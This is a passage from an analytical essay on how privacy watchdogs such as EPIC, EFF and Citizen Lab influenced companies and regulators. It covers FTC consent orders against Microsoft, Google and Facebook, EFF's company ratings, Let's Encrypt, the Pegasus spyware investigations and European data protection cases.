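The case ended in August 2002. The FTC alleged that Microsoft had not taken reasonable steps to protect the data, and that paying through Passport was, for most people, no safer than paying the same site directly. It also alleged that Passport kept a record of each user's sign-ins that the privacy policy didn't mention. Microsoft agreed to stop misrepresenting its practices, to set up a security programme and to have an independent professional certify it every two years. The FTC did not fine Microsoft, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Cuts Passport Deal With FTC*. The settlement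 brought two decades of government oversight, according to *Microsoft settles privacy complaint with U.S. over 'Passport' Internet service* (2002), an Associated Press story carried by News On 6.

The FTC said it had opened its investigation following the complaint, which is strong evidence that EPIC's coalition caused this order. The order's effect on Passport is less clear. According to the consultancy Galexia, EPIC told the commission that the settlement left some privacy hazards in place, and alleged that Microsoft had had further security breaches since the complaint. European regulators were also pressing for changes at the time. EPIC's *Microsoft Passport Investigation Docket* records that Microsoft was to modify the service to meet European privacy rules, so the FTC did not cause every later improvement.

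EPIC deserves less credit for the ChoicePoint case, although its early warning was correct. ChoicePoint sold personal records, including Social Security numbers and credit histories, to more than 50,000 businesses. In December 2004 EPIC complained that the company was selling these records without the safeguards of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which limits who may see a credit report. Early in 2005 ChoicePoint acknowledged that it had sold records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. The number of people affected turned out to be more than 163,000.

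The January 2006 settlement required ChoicePoint to pay a $10 million penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million to compensate victims. The FTC could fine the company for a first offence because the credit reporting law, unlike the FTC Act, allows that. ChoicePoint also had to verify the businesses that bought credit reports, visit some of them in person, and pay for outside security audits until 2026.

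The FTC didn't mention EPIC in its announcement. EPIC (2006) criticised the commission for doing nothing until the press reported the sale to identity thieves, and credited California with exposing the problem. A California law required companies to tell people when their data had been lost. EPIC's complaint to the FTC may have helped the commission's lawyers once they started, but the scandal would probably have forced an investigation without it.

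The order changed the customer screening that had let the thieves in, but it did not stop ChoicePoint from selling personal records. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that the company's revenue rose 15 per cent in 2005 to a record $1.1 billion, so the $15 million equalled about five days' sales. In 2009 ChoicePoint paid another $275,000 after the FTC alleged that it had switched off a security monitoring tool for four months, during which someone got into its records again.

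### Google Buzz

Google launched Buzz, a social network inside Gmail, its email service, on 9 February 2010. Buzz built each user's network from the people they emailed most and made that list public by default. For some users, the list revealed contact with ex-spouses, patients or a competitor they were talking to about a job. Gmail offered a choice between "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox", but the FTC alleged that some people who clicked the second option were enrolled in parts of Buzz anyway.

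EPIC filed its complaint on 16 February, a week after the launch. Google had already changed Buzz twice after users protested. On 13 February, for example, it stopped automatically choosing whom people would follow and began suggesting names instead. The complaint can't have caused those changes, but EPIC explained in it why they were not enough.

The FTC announced a settlement in March 2011 and made it final that October. The order forbade Google to misrepresent its privacy practices and required it to get users' consent before sharing their information more widely than it had promised. It also required outside audits every two years for 20 years and, for the first time in any FTC settlement, a comprehensive, company-wide privacy programme. The FTC acknowledged EPIC's complaint but did not say, as it had in the Passport case, that the complaint had started the investigation. The evidence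 that EPIC's complaint influenced the FTC is still at least moderate, and perhaps a little stronger, because both made the same main charge, that Google had used information people gave it for email to build a social network.

Google then closed Buzz. EPIC's *In re Google Buzz* lists the closure among the results of the case, but the order didn't require it, and Google had already launched a replacement, Google+. Users also brought a class action. Google settled it for $8.5 million, according to Courthouse News, and most of the money went to nonprofits as a cy pres award.

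EPIC's other complaints against Google mostly failed. MediaPost's *Buzz* noted that privacy advocates had complained about Google many times before, but that the Buzz case was the first time the FTC had charged the company. The FTC also let Google buy the advertising company DoubleClick over EPIC's objection. The commission adopted none of the recommendations in the public comments on the Buzz settlement, according to EPIC's *FTC Finalizes Google Buzz Settlement but Fails to Adopt Any Recommended Safeguards* (2011).

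### Who can enforce an order

Three months after the Buzz order became final, Google announced that it would combine the data it held on each user from more than 60 services into a single profile. EPIC thought this plainly broke the order. On 8 February 2012, EPIC sued the FTC, asking a federal court to make the commission enforce the order before the change took effect on 1 March.

EPIC lost its case in sixteen days. Judge Amy Berman Jackson relied on *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, because the agency has to weigh its chances of success and the other uses of its staff. EPIC pointed out that under the FTC Act anyone who violates an order "shall forfeit" a penalty. The judge replied that this wording obliged the violator to pay but didn't require the FTC to do anything. EPIC also conceded that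 it had not yet asked the FTC to act.

In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Federal Trade Commission* (2012), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia took no position on whether Google's plan broke the order, but said that EPIC and others had raised serious concerns that might well be legitimate. An appeals court upheld the ruling on 5 March, and Google went ahead. European regulators later found the same change unlawful.

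So a watchdog could help bring about an order, but it was not a party to the order and had no say in whether anyone enforced it. The FTC did enforce the Google order once. In August 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over charges that it had tracked users of Apple's Safari browser after telling them it would not. The fine was a record for breaking an FTC order and equal to roughly four hours of Google's revenue that year. A newspaper had exposed the tracking that February, drawing on work by Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher.

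In August 2018 EPIC told the FTC in a letter that Google's location tracking also violated the order. The FTC replied within days that it was already reviewing Google's compliance. But private lawyers and state attorneys general obtained the settlements over the tracking.

### Facebook, from complaint to $5 billion

In December 2009 Facebook changed its site so that some information users had set as private, such as their list of friends, became public. EPIC and other groups complained to the FTC that month and again in 2010. They objected to the forced disclosure and to what Facebook told people about outside developers, who made the games and quizzes on the site. A user who installed one of these apps could give its developer friends' data as well as their own.

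The FTC announced a settlement with Facebook in November 2011 over eight counts. One was that choosing "Friends Only" did not keep a user's information from the apps that his or her friends used. Facebook agreed to get consent before overriding people's privacy settings, cut off access to deleted accounts' material within 30 days, run a privacy programme and submit to outside audits for 20 years. Ad Law Access' *Facebook Settlement with the FTC Includes Stringent Privacy Requirements* (2011) compared the terms to Google's. As with Buzz, the FTC acknowledged the complaints by EPIC and its allies but did not call them the cause. EPIC asked for stronger terms during the comment period, but the commission made the order final in August 2012 (EPIC, *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Facebook*, 2012).

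Four months later, the FTC alleged, Facebook removed the notice on its main privacy page telling users that their friends' apps could get their data. Facebook continued to share this data, and although it announced in April 2014 that it would stop, it gave existing apps another year. The FTC alleged that it kept sharing friends' data with some developers until at least June 2018. Cambridge Analytica, a firm that worked on political campaigns, obtained data on up to 87 million people through an app that collected friends' data, the practice the FTC had described in 2011.

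Outside audits of Facebook did not stop the Cambridge Analytica data leak. EPIC sued for the audit records under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained emails in which FTC staff worried about the 2015 audit. The staff told Facebook that the auditor, PwC, had not shown whether the privacy programme dealt with the companies Facebook had bought. They had similar concerns about the 2017 audit, which covered the period of the leak. The emails show that the regulator knew of gaps and let the arrangement continue, but not that a better audit would have caught the leak.

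EPIC argued that the FTC could have prevented the Cambridge Analytica affair by enforcing the order. That is plausible, but the order forbade Facebook to mislead people about sharing with friends' apps, rather than banning the sharing outright, which would have been easier to police.

The FTC reopened its investigation in March 2018, after the press had reported the affair and consumer groups had demanded action. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere. The new 20-year order required a privacy committee on the company's board and a privacy review of every new or changed product. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter and risked criminal penalties for a false statement. Auditors had to do their own testing rather than rely mainly on what Facebook's managers told them. The order also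 barred Facebook from using phone numbers that people had given for security to target advertising.

The FTC (2019) named no complainant this time, and journalists probably did more than EPIC to reopen the case. But the legal basis for the $5 billion penalty was that Facebook had broken the earlier order, which EPIC's 2009 complaint had helped to produce. The penalty came ten years after that complaint and may be the most valuable result EPIC ever got from the FTC.

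### Did the orders change anything?

The commissioners approved the Facebook settlement by three votes to two, with Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter voting against it. Chopra objected that it left the incentive behind the violations unchanged, since Facebook would still make its money by collecting data to target advertisements. The majority replied that a court would probably have given the FTC less. Consumer Reports (2019) called the penalty historic in size but not enough to make a real difference, and wanted Congress to give the commission more authority and resources. The penalty equalled about 33 days of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The media scholars Holt and Parks (2021), in *The Labor of Digital Privacy Advocacy in the Era of Big Tech*, dismissed American privacy fines in general as "occasional and inconsequential".

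The best reply to this criticism comes from Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, Berkeley scholars who interviewed the heads of privacy at large companies. In a 2011 article and a 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, they argued that the FTC's influence went well beyond the companies it charged. Because companies couldn't be sure what the commission would treat as deceptive or unfair next, they needed specialists to anticipate it. Those specialists could cite the latest consent order when an engineer or a sales manager resisted them. Bamberger and Mulligan compared five countries and found some of the strongest privacy departments in the United States, despite its patchy laws.

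I'd-be-fired-otherwise pressure of this kind is hard to measure.

The first round of interviews covered only nine American privacy officers, chosen because their peers regarded them as leaders, and they may have overstated how much their own jobs mattered. Facebook had privacy staff and outside auditors throughout the years when, according to the FTC, it was violating its order. The orders created jobs and paperwork, and probably some better products, but they were poor at stopping a practice that the company had a strong commercial reason to continue.

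### Sony BMG's hidden software

A lawsuit could sometimes get results faster, as EFF found in 2005. Sony BMG, one of the largest record companies, was selling music CDs that installed copy-protection software on Windows computers. On 31 October Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, wrote on his blog that he had found one of these programs, XCP, on his computer. XCP was a rootkit, software that conceals itself from the computer's owner. It hid every file whose name began with certain characters. Anyone who wrote a virus could hide it by starting its file name with the same characters, and someone did so within two weeks. Ed Felten and Alex Halderman at Princeton University then found that the tool Sony BMG offered for removing XCP opened a new security hole.

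Sony BMG began recalling the XCP discs in mid-November, a few days before EFF and two law firms filed a class action on 21 November, so the recall was mostly due to Russinovich and the publicity that followed. EFF's lawsuit mattered more for a second program, MediaMax, which was on many more discs and which the recall didn't cover. At EFF's request, the security firm iSEC Partners examined MediaMax and found a flaw that could let an ordinary user take control of a shared computer. Sony BMG and EFF announced the flaw together in December, along with a patch.

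In May 2006, a federal court in New York approved a settlement of the combined class actions. People who had bought an XCP disc could exchange it for one without XCP and choose either $7.50 and one free album download, or three album downloads. Buyers of MediaMax discs also got free downloads. Sony BMG agreed to stop making discs with either program. For about two years, it also had to submit any new copy protection to independent experts for testing, tell buyers about it clearly and give them a way to remove it.

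This is strong evidence of a documented change, because the terms were binding and directly addressed the researchers' findings. EFF shares the credit with the other plaintiffs' lawyers and with Texas, which sued on the same day. The large record companies soon abandoned copy-protected CDs, although the growth of downloads also gave them a commercial reason to do so. EFF also had advantages that EPIC lacked against Google and Facebook. Anyone with the right skills could analyse the software at home, and the plaintiffs had paid for a product that damaged their computers.

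### The FTC in 2026

The FTC still uses consent orders. In August 2026 it finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms paid $930,000 for deceiving business customers by falsely claiming to offer "active listening", an AI-powered marketing service (FTC, 2026). That month the FTC, California and Utah jointly sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers over its billing and data sharing (PYMNTS, *FTC Lawsuit Signals Regulatory Linkage of Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). But the FTC has withdrawn a policy that required health apps to warn users when their medical data leaked, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*.

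More significantly, the FTC is no longer independent of the president. In March 2025 President Trump fired Commissioner Slaughter, telling her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the firing was lawful. It overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect commissioners from dismissal without cause, as Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. A president can now dismiss commissioners who pursue a company he favours, and under the reasoning in EPIC's 2012 case, a watchdog can't ask a court to make the FTC act.

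Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, is disputing the FTC's control over the $5 billion settlement. In 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the terms and stop Meta from profiting from data on users under 18. In November 2026 Meta's lawyer told a federal judge in Washington that only his court had jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

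States have won much larger sums. Meta reached a $17 billion settlement with a group of them in 2026, and they have also demanded new laws to protect children online (Law360, *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough*). In a separate case in New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had lied wilfully on 26 occasions, including about its investigation of outside apps after the Cambridge Analytica affair (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). Wargotz (2026), in *Zuckerberg can't buy his way out of this one*, put the jury's figure at $219 billion and argued that states must act when federal regulators fail. The judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*), five times what the FTC had obtained for the whole country.

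## 2001 to 2026: company ratings, free security tools and spyware forensics

EPIC's complaints achieved little unless the FTC chose to act on them. Groups with technical staff could act without a regulator by publishing comparisons of companies' policies, giving away software that protected people directly, or examining an attack on someone's phone to work out who had built the spyware.

### EFF's stars

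In 2010 the US government demanded data about several Twitter users for its investigation of WikiLeaks, which had published secret US documents. Twitter fought for the right to tell the users about the demand. EFF wanted other companies to do the same, and in April 2011 it published a chart rating twelve large internet companies, with a petition asking them to improve. EFF's supporters later voted to add Dropbox to the chart.

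A company could earn a star, or half a star for partial progress, in each of four categories:

- promising to tell users when the government asks for their data;
- publishing its rules for police requests and figures on how often it hands data over;
- resisting excessive demands in court;
- supporting stronger privacy law in Congress.

No company had four full stars at the launch, according to EFF's *Who Has Your Back?* (2011).

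EFF scored companies only on what they had published. Its standards were ones that at least one company already met, which made it hard for others to call them impossible. EFF also showed each company its findings before publication and invited the company to point to better policies. It raised its standards as companies met them. In 2013, for example, it began asking whether a company insisted on a warrant before giving police the content of messages.

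The table counts the companies that EFF credited with three of these practices.

| Edition | Companies rated | Publish figures on government requests | Publish rules for police requests | Promise to tell users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2012 | 18 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2013 | 18 | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| 2014 | 26 | 20 | most | 20 |
| 2017 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 16 |

By 2017 EFF gave credit only to companies that promised to warn users before handing over their data and, if a gag order or an emergency prevented that, to tell them afterwards. The fall in the last column therefore doesn't mean that companies became more secretive.

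### Separating the ratings from Snowden

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), about the agency's access to data held by big technology companies. EFF had published its 2013 company ratings a few weeks earlier. Of the eighteen companies rated in both 2013 and 2014, seven published figures on government requests before the Snowden documents appeared, and fifteen did a year later.

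EFF attributed the new policies mostly to Snowden's disclosures. *Who Has Your Back? 2014* called the policies "likely a reaction" to the disclosures, and *Who Has Your Back? 2017* called the disclosures "a major catalyst". These statements are fairly convincing because an organisation has little reason to understate its own influence. In January 2014 the government had also begun to let companies report the number of secret national security requests in broad ranges, which gave them more to publish.

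The ratings probably mattered more in the year before Snowden. Among the sixteen companies in both the 2012 and 2013 editions, the number that published their rules for police requests rose from five to ten. No comparable scandal explains the rise, so it is moderate evidence that the ratings had an effect. However, this was one of the easier things EFF asked for, since a company that already had such rules only had to post them. The number of the sixteen that promised to tell users about requests for their data rose only from five to six. EFF's *Who Has Your Back? 2013* (2013) took away Google's half-star in that category because Google had started promising notice only "when appropriate".

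The eight companies that EFF first rated in 2014 offer a rough comparison group. Five of the eight published figures on government requests, compared with fifteen of the eighteen companies rated earlier. Seven of the eight promised to tell users about such requests, compared with thirteen of the eighteen. Companies without a history of ratings were therefore doing about as well as the others. But the group was small and included two nonprofits and Wickr, which sold private messaging. EFF had also contacted all eight before publication, so they had some time to improve.

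A few cases suggest that companies wrote policies with the stars in mind. Apple went from one star in 2013 to six in 2014. EFF gave it credit for telling users based on a policy that Apple hadn't yet published. For the court category, EFF relied on a sentence that Apple was about to add to its next transparency report, saying that where an order was doubtful "we challenge it and have done so in the past year". The small phone company CREDO Mobile, which also earned six stars, had almost the same sentence in its police guidelines. EFF criticised Amazon in three successive editions for publishing no figures. Amazon released its first ones days before the 2015 edition, which EFF noted when it announced the results.

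Companies also liked good scores. Two small firms, Sonic.net and SpiderOak, asked EFF to rate them, according to EFF's *Who Has Your Back?* (2012). Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, boasted in *We Proudly Have Your Back* (2014) of its five stars in a separate edition on copyright complaints. The technology blog Techdirt argued in *EFF Ranks Service Providers For Who Stands Up To Copyright/Trademark Bullies* that the original ratings "really did help shame many companies". Most likely, Snowden persuaded most companies to publish something, and EFF's criteria influenced what they published and when.

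The ratings changed the big telephone and cable companies much less. AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon were the four lowest scorers in 2017. Many of their customers had little choice of provider, so the companies could probably ignore a bad score without losing much business.

The stars also measured companies' promises more than their conduct. Yahoo had fought a government demand in a secret court for years, but EFF couldn't give it credit for that in the early editions because Yahoo was forbidden to discuss the case until July 2013. Yahoo still held the star for resisting demands in court because of a different case. EFF acknowledged that it could not evaluate secret surveillance at all.

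In 2018 EFF switched the ratings to how platforms remove users' posts. Crocker, Gebhart and colleagues rated sixteen platforms in *Who Has Your Back?* (2019), and only Reddit met all six criteria. EFF seems to have published no American edition since, but groups abroad have continued to use the format. In Paraguay, the nonprofit TEDIC rated four internet providers, including Starlink, in June 2026. Samaniego (2026) found in *Who Has Your Back?* that none met half of the 22 criteria, with scores from 14 to 48 per cent. Paraguay passed its first comprehensive data protection law in 2025, so some of what TEDIC used to recommend as good practice is now required by law.

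### Ranking Digital Rights

Rebecca MacKinnon, a former CNN journalist, started a more ambitious rating, Ranking Digital Rights, at New America, a Washington think tank. It published its first index in November 2015. The index rated 16 internet and telephone companies from several countries on privacy and free expression, and by 2019 it covered 24, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ranking Digital Rights*.

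Researchers at Ranking Digital Rights break each topic into small questions about what a company discloses. Each answer earns full, half or no credit, and the company's score is the average, expressed as a percentage. Ranking Digital Rights (2025) says it scores more than 300 aspects. A company therefore can't raise its score much with one well-placed sentence, as it could with EFF's stars. But the percentage is harder for a reporter to explain, and because it has no pass mark, there is no count of companies that met the standard.

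The evidence that the index changed companies is weaker than the evidence that EFF's stars did. By 2019 most of the companies had improved to varying degrees, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ranking Digital Rights 2019 index finds tech companies 'still failing'*, although a majority still disclosed too little about how they governed themselves. The GDPR took effect in 2018 and required companies to tell users much more about their data, so some of the improvement would have happened without the index. Ranking Digital Rights has said it helped three telephone companies improve their human rights policies, but the evidence for that is weak.

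The 2025 edition covered the big internet platforms for the first time in three years and found that they were stagnating and that some published less than before. Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) noted that some of the clearer gains came from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, mainly in what they disclosed about governance. Those gains show the limits of scoring disclosure, because a Chinese company can explain its procedures more fully and still have to give the state whatever it demands.

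The project has survived with difficulty. In 2024 it moved from New America to the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies, and it left in April 2026. It is now independent, and the nonprofit Superbloom Design handles its money, according to Altiorem's *Ranking Digital Rights*. Its small team rates 26 companies. Three years between editions is a long time if the aim is to make companies worry about the next one. The groups now grading AI companies on safety have to solve the same problem.

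### Free certificates

Unlike the ratings, Let's Encrypt did not need to persuade companies to keep a promise. If a website doesn't encrypt its pages, anyone who controls part of the network between the site and its reader can see or alter them. To encrypt them, the site needs a certificate, a small file in which an organisation that browsers trust confirms that the site's encryption key belongs to its web address. Site owners used to buy certificates, install them by hand and repeat the process when they expired. The blog post *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates* calls this "fairly expensive and a really annoying process", which helps to explain why small sites seldom encrypted their pages.

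EFF, the Firefox maker Mozilla and researchers at the University of Michigan set out to make website certificates free and automatic. They and their partners created a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run Let's Encrypt, which issued its first publicly trusted certificate in September 2015. A program on the website's server requests a certificate. Let's Encrypt sends back a random code, which the program places at an agreed address on the site. Finding the code there shows Let's Encrypt that the requester controls the site, so it issues a certificate that lasts about three months. The program installs the certificate and repeats the process before it expires. EFF develops Certbot, one of the best-known of these programs. Because the process is automatic at both ends, each additional certificate costs almost nothing, and ISRG can give them away.

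According to ISRG (2025), 39 per cent of page loads were encrypted when Let's Encrypt started, and the share is now over 95 per cent in many parts of the world. ISRG's *10 years*, which uses Firefox data, gives a starting share below 30 per cent. It reports that the worldwide share rose to around 80 per cent in about five years and has been steady since, and that the American share is near 95 per cent. The two starting figures probably refer to different dates.

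Let's Encrypt grew from 492 million websites to 762 million in one year. W3Techs' independent survey, *Usage statistics and market share of Let's Encrypt as SSL certificate authority*, finds its certificates on 60.5 per cent of all websites.

Let's Encrypt caused only part of the rise in encryption, and ISRG doesn't claim all the credit. Most page loads go to large sites, which could always afford certificates, and many of them encrypted their pages for other reasons, including the Snowden disclosures. In 2018 Google's Chrome browser began labelling every unencrypted page "not secure", which put pressure on the remaining sites. Let's Encrypt matters most for small sites. Nobody knows how many of them would have paid for a certificate, but it is hard to believe that hundreds of millions would have. Google would also have found it harder to press these sites to encrypt if they had no free way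 to do it.

As with encryption exports in the 1990s, most large companies wanted the same thing as the watchdogs, and several of them help fund ISRG. The main losers were the firms that sold certificates. EFF has since retired HTTPS Everywhere because browsers now do the same job.

### The same signal with and without a law

Advertising companies had much more to lose from Do Not Track, which privacy researchers proposed in 2009. It was technically trivial. A browser would add a line to each request, telling the website that the user didn't want to be tracked. Firefox offered the setting in 2011, and the other main browsers followed.

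No law made websites obey the signal, so its effect depended on an agreement about what it meant. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, brought advertisers, browser makers and privacy advocates together to write one. They argued for years over whether a site receiving the signal had to stop collecting data or only stop using it to choose advertisements. In 2012 Microsoft announced that it would switch the signal on by default. Advertisers replied that the signal would then no longer show what the user had chosen, which gave them a respectable reason to ignore it. Jonathan Mayer, the researcher who had exposed Google's tracking of Safari users, resigned from the group in 2013. The consortium closed the group in January 2019, and very few websites had ever honoured the signal.

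EFF, Mozilla and others tried again in 2020 with Global Privacy Control. The browser sends an almost identical line, but under the California Consumer Privacy Act, businesses must treat this one as a resident's request to stop selling or sharing their personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's claims that it had, among other things, ignored the signal. Several states have since jointly investigated other companies, according to Sourcepoint's *Multi-State Privacy Investigation Targets GPC Compliance*.

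The law bound websites but not browser makers, as the law firm BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025) explains. People whose browser lacks an opt-out setting have to find and install an add-on. *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026), a guide from the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, explains how. From 1 January 2027, every browser maker must offer the setting and make it easy to find. California is the first state to require this, according to JD Supra's *Web Browsers Must Allow Users to Opt Out*.

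EPIC's *California Enacts Privacy Law Allowing Residents to Protect Their Personal Data Online* (2025) records that EPIC supported the law and an earlier version that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its support was probably one influence among several. The contrast between the two signals is more informative, because they used nearly the same technology against the same industry, with some of the same advocates behind them, and companies began to comply when ignoring the signal could cost them money. The newer signal also covers only the sale and sharing of data, not every kind of tracking, which may have made it easier to write into law.

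### A text message in the Emirates

Citizen Lab investigates digital attacks on activists and journalists. Ronald Deibert founded it at the University of Toronto in 2001. It is part of the university rather than a separate nonprofit, but it works much like a watchdog. It relies mainly on foundation grants and describes its research as independent of government and corporate interests.

In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates, received a text message on his iPhone that offered evidence of torture in Emirati prisons and contained a link. Deibert (2025), in *Chasing Shadows Excerpt*, describes the message as bait designed specifically for him. Mansoor had been targeted with spyware before, and he sent the message to Citizen Lab without opening the link.

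Bill Marczak and John Scott-Railton, two of the lab's researchers, opened the link on their own iPhone and recorded what happened. The web page used three flaws in sequence, all unknown to Apple. The first let the page run code in the phone's browser. The other two let that code locate and then take over the core of the operating system. The page could then install a program that collected the owner's messages, calls and location. The security firm Lookout helped with the analysis.

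Two clues led to the maker. The link pointed to a web address in a network of servers that the lab had already connected to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. The program's code also contained references to Pegasus, the name of an NSO product in leaked marketing material. Such flaws were extremely valuable at the time, which is why Marczak and Scott-Railton (2016) titled their report *The Million Dollar Dissident*.

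The lab found the attack on 10 August, told Apple about the flaws at once and kept them secret until Apple had fixed them. Apple released the fix, iOS 9.3.5, on 25 August, the day the lab published its report, according to Citizen Lab (2016). Apple credited Citizen Lab and Lookout in its notes on the update. This is strong evidence that the lab's work led to a change, which reached every iPhone owner who installed the update. However, Apple needed no pressure because it wanted its phones to be secure. The Emirati authorities still arrested Mansoor in March 2017, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

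NSO found new flaws. In 2021 Citizen Lab identified another flaw, which exposed 1.65 billion Apple devices to Pegasus, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Spy Who Came in Through*.

### What happened to NSO

The United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, so American companies now need a licence to sell it technology. The Commerce Department said NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and others. Citizen Lab and Amnesty International had both been documenting such cases for five years, and a group of newspapers had published a large investigation of Pegasus that July. Citizen Lab's work very probably contributed to the blacklisting, but nobody can say how much.

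WhatsApp and its owner, Facebook (now Meta), brought the most important lawsuit, suing NSO in October 2019. Earlier that year, NSO's customers had used WhatsApp's calling system to attack about 1,400 people's phones, and targets didn't have to answer the call. HWSW's *Fittyet hány az amerikai bíróság ítéletére a Pegasus fejlesztője* (2026), a Hungarian news article, traces the suit to Citizen Lab's publication of the flaw, but WhatsApp said it had detected the attack itself and that Citizen Lab then helped it identify activists and journalists among the victims. Meta was an odd ally for privacy advocates, since it had agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion three months before the suit. But it had engineers who could trace the attack, money for six years of litigation, and a clear legal complaint about the misuse of its servers.

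In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages against NSO. In October Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that this was excessive and cut it to $4 million, according to *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025). (Some accounts give $4.4 million, which includes compensation for WhatsApp's costs.) Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users. This could cost NSO much more than the damages, because its business is selling access to people's phones.

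Enforcing the court order has proved difficult. In June 2026 Meta said it had disrupted new attempts, which it linked to NSO, to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links. It asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). Its evidence was a statement by one of its security engineers, who had found 23 new accounts with technical features that Meta associated with NSO's testing. Meta didn't explain in detail how the engineer had recognised the accounts, because spyware makers could use the explanation to avoid detection.

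Hamilton refused the request on 16 October 2026. The judge wrote that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail it gave and had not provided the clear and convincing evidence that contempt requires (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, said that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Apple had already dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information.

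The injunction still stands, and the judge's position is understandable, since a court can't punish a company based on an analysis that nobody else can check. Citizen Lab didn't have this problem in 2016, because it could give Apple's engineers a working attack to test.

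## 2011 to 2026: European data protection cases

When EPIC sued the FTC in 2012 to make the agency enforce its order against Google, the court said it had no power to interfere. In Europe, a regulator has to deal with a privacy complaint, and the complainant can go to court if the regulator does nothing. European law has also covered nearly every use of personal data since the 1990s, so a watchdog there doesn't need to show that a company broke a promise.

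### What the law allows

Every EU country has a data protection authority. Under a 1995 directive, these authorities had to hear complaints from anyone or an association acting for them. The GDPR, which replaced the directive in 2018, also requires them to investigate as far as is appropriate. If an authority hasn't dealt with a complaint or reported on its progress within three months, the complainant can sue it. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people appoint a nonprofit to bring the complaint or lawsuit for them. Member states may also let nonprofits act without instructions from anyone affected.

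The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, can strike down EU laws that conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding in 2009 and includes a right to data protection. A national court that doubts whether an EU law is valid has to send the question to Luxembourg. American courts can strike down laws too, but plaintiffs often can't get them to rule on whether a law is valid. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs, who included Amnesty International, couldn't prove that the agency would intercept their messages.

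In 2006 Digital Rights Ireland, a small group run by volunteers, sued the Irish government over an EU directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Companies had to store these records for six months to two years in case the police wanted them. The Irish High Court let the group argue on behalf of the public and referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which heard it together with an Austrian case brought by more than 11,000 people. On 8 April 2014 the court struck down the whole directive because it covered practically everyone in Europe, whether or not the police suspected them of anything.

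The ruling is strong evidence of a watchdog's effect, since the court was deciding the group's own lawsuit. But each country's data retention law stayed in force until a court or legislature removed it. Austria's constitutional court annulled the Austrian law within three months, Britain passed a replacement that July, and Ireland kept its law for years. The losing side was also the state, and the companies had never asked to store the records.

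### Max Schrems and Facebook

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, spent a term in California in 2011 and came away thinking that Facebook didn't take European privacy law seriously. He asked the company for his own data and received about 1,200 pages, including messages he had deleted. He then filed 22 complaints with the Data Protection Commission in Ireland, where Facebook has its European headquarters. The commission audited Facebook, and in 2012 the company switched off face recognition, the subject of one of the complaints, for European users. That is at least moderate evidence that the complaints worked. Schrems withdrew them in 2014 without ever getting a formal decision.

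In June 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, Schrems filed another complaint, which eventually reached the Court of Justice. EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. In 2000 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had decided that American companies met this standard if they signed up to the Safe Harbor principles. More than 4,000 had done so. Schrems argued that the principles were worthless if the NSA could read the data anyway. The Irish regulator called the complaint frivolous and refused to investigate, because the Commission had already decided the question.

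Schrems sued the regulator. In October 2015, in *Schrems I*, the Court of Justice ruled that a regulator must examine such a complaint whatever the European Commission has decided. It also struck down Safe Harbor. The judges held that protection in the other country had to be "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU, and that Europeans had no legal remedy against American surveillance.

The European Commission and the US government negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, which took effect in 2016. Facebook relied mainly on standard contracts, in which the American recipient of the data promises to protect it to European standards. In *Schrems II*, in July 2020, the court struck down Privacy Shield for much the same reasons as Safe Harbor. It allowed the contracts to continue, but required the regulator to halt transfers where the law of the receiving country stopped the recipient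 from keeping its promises.

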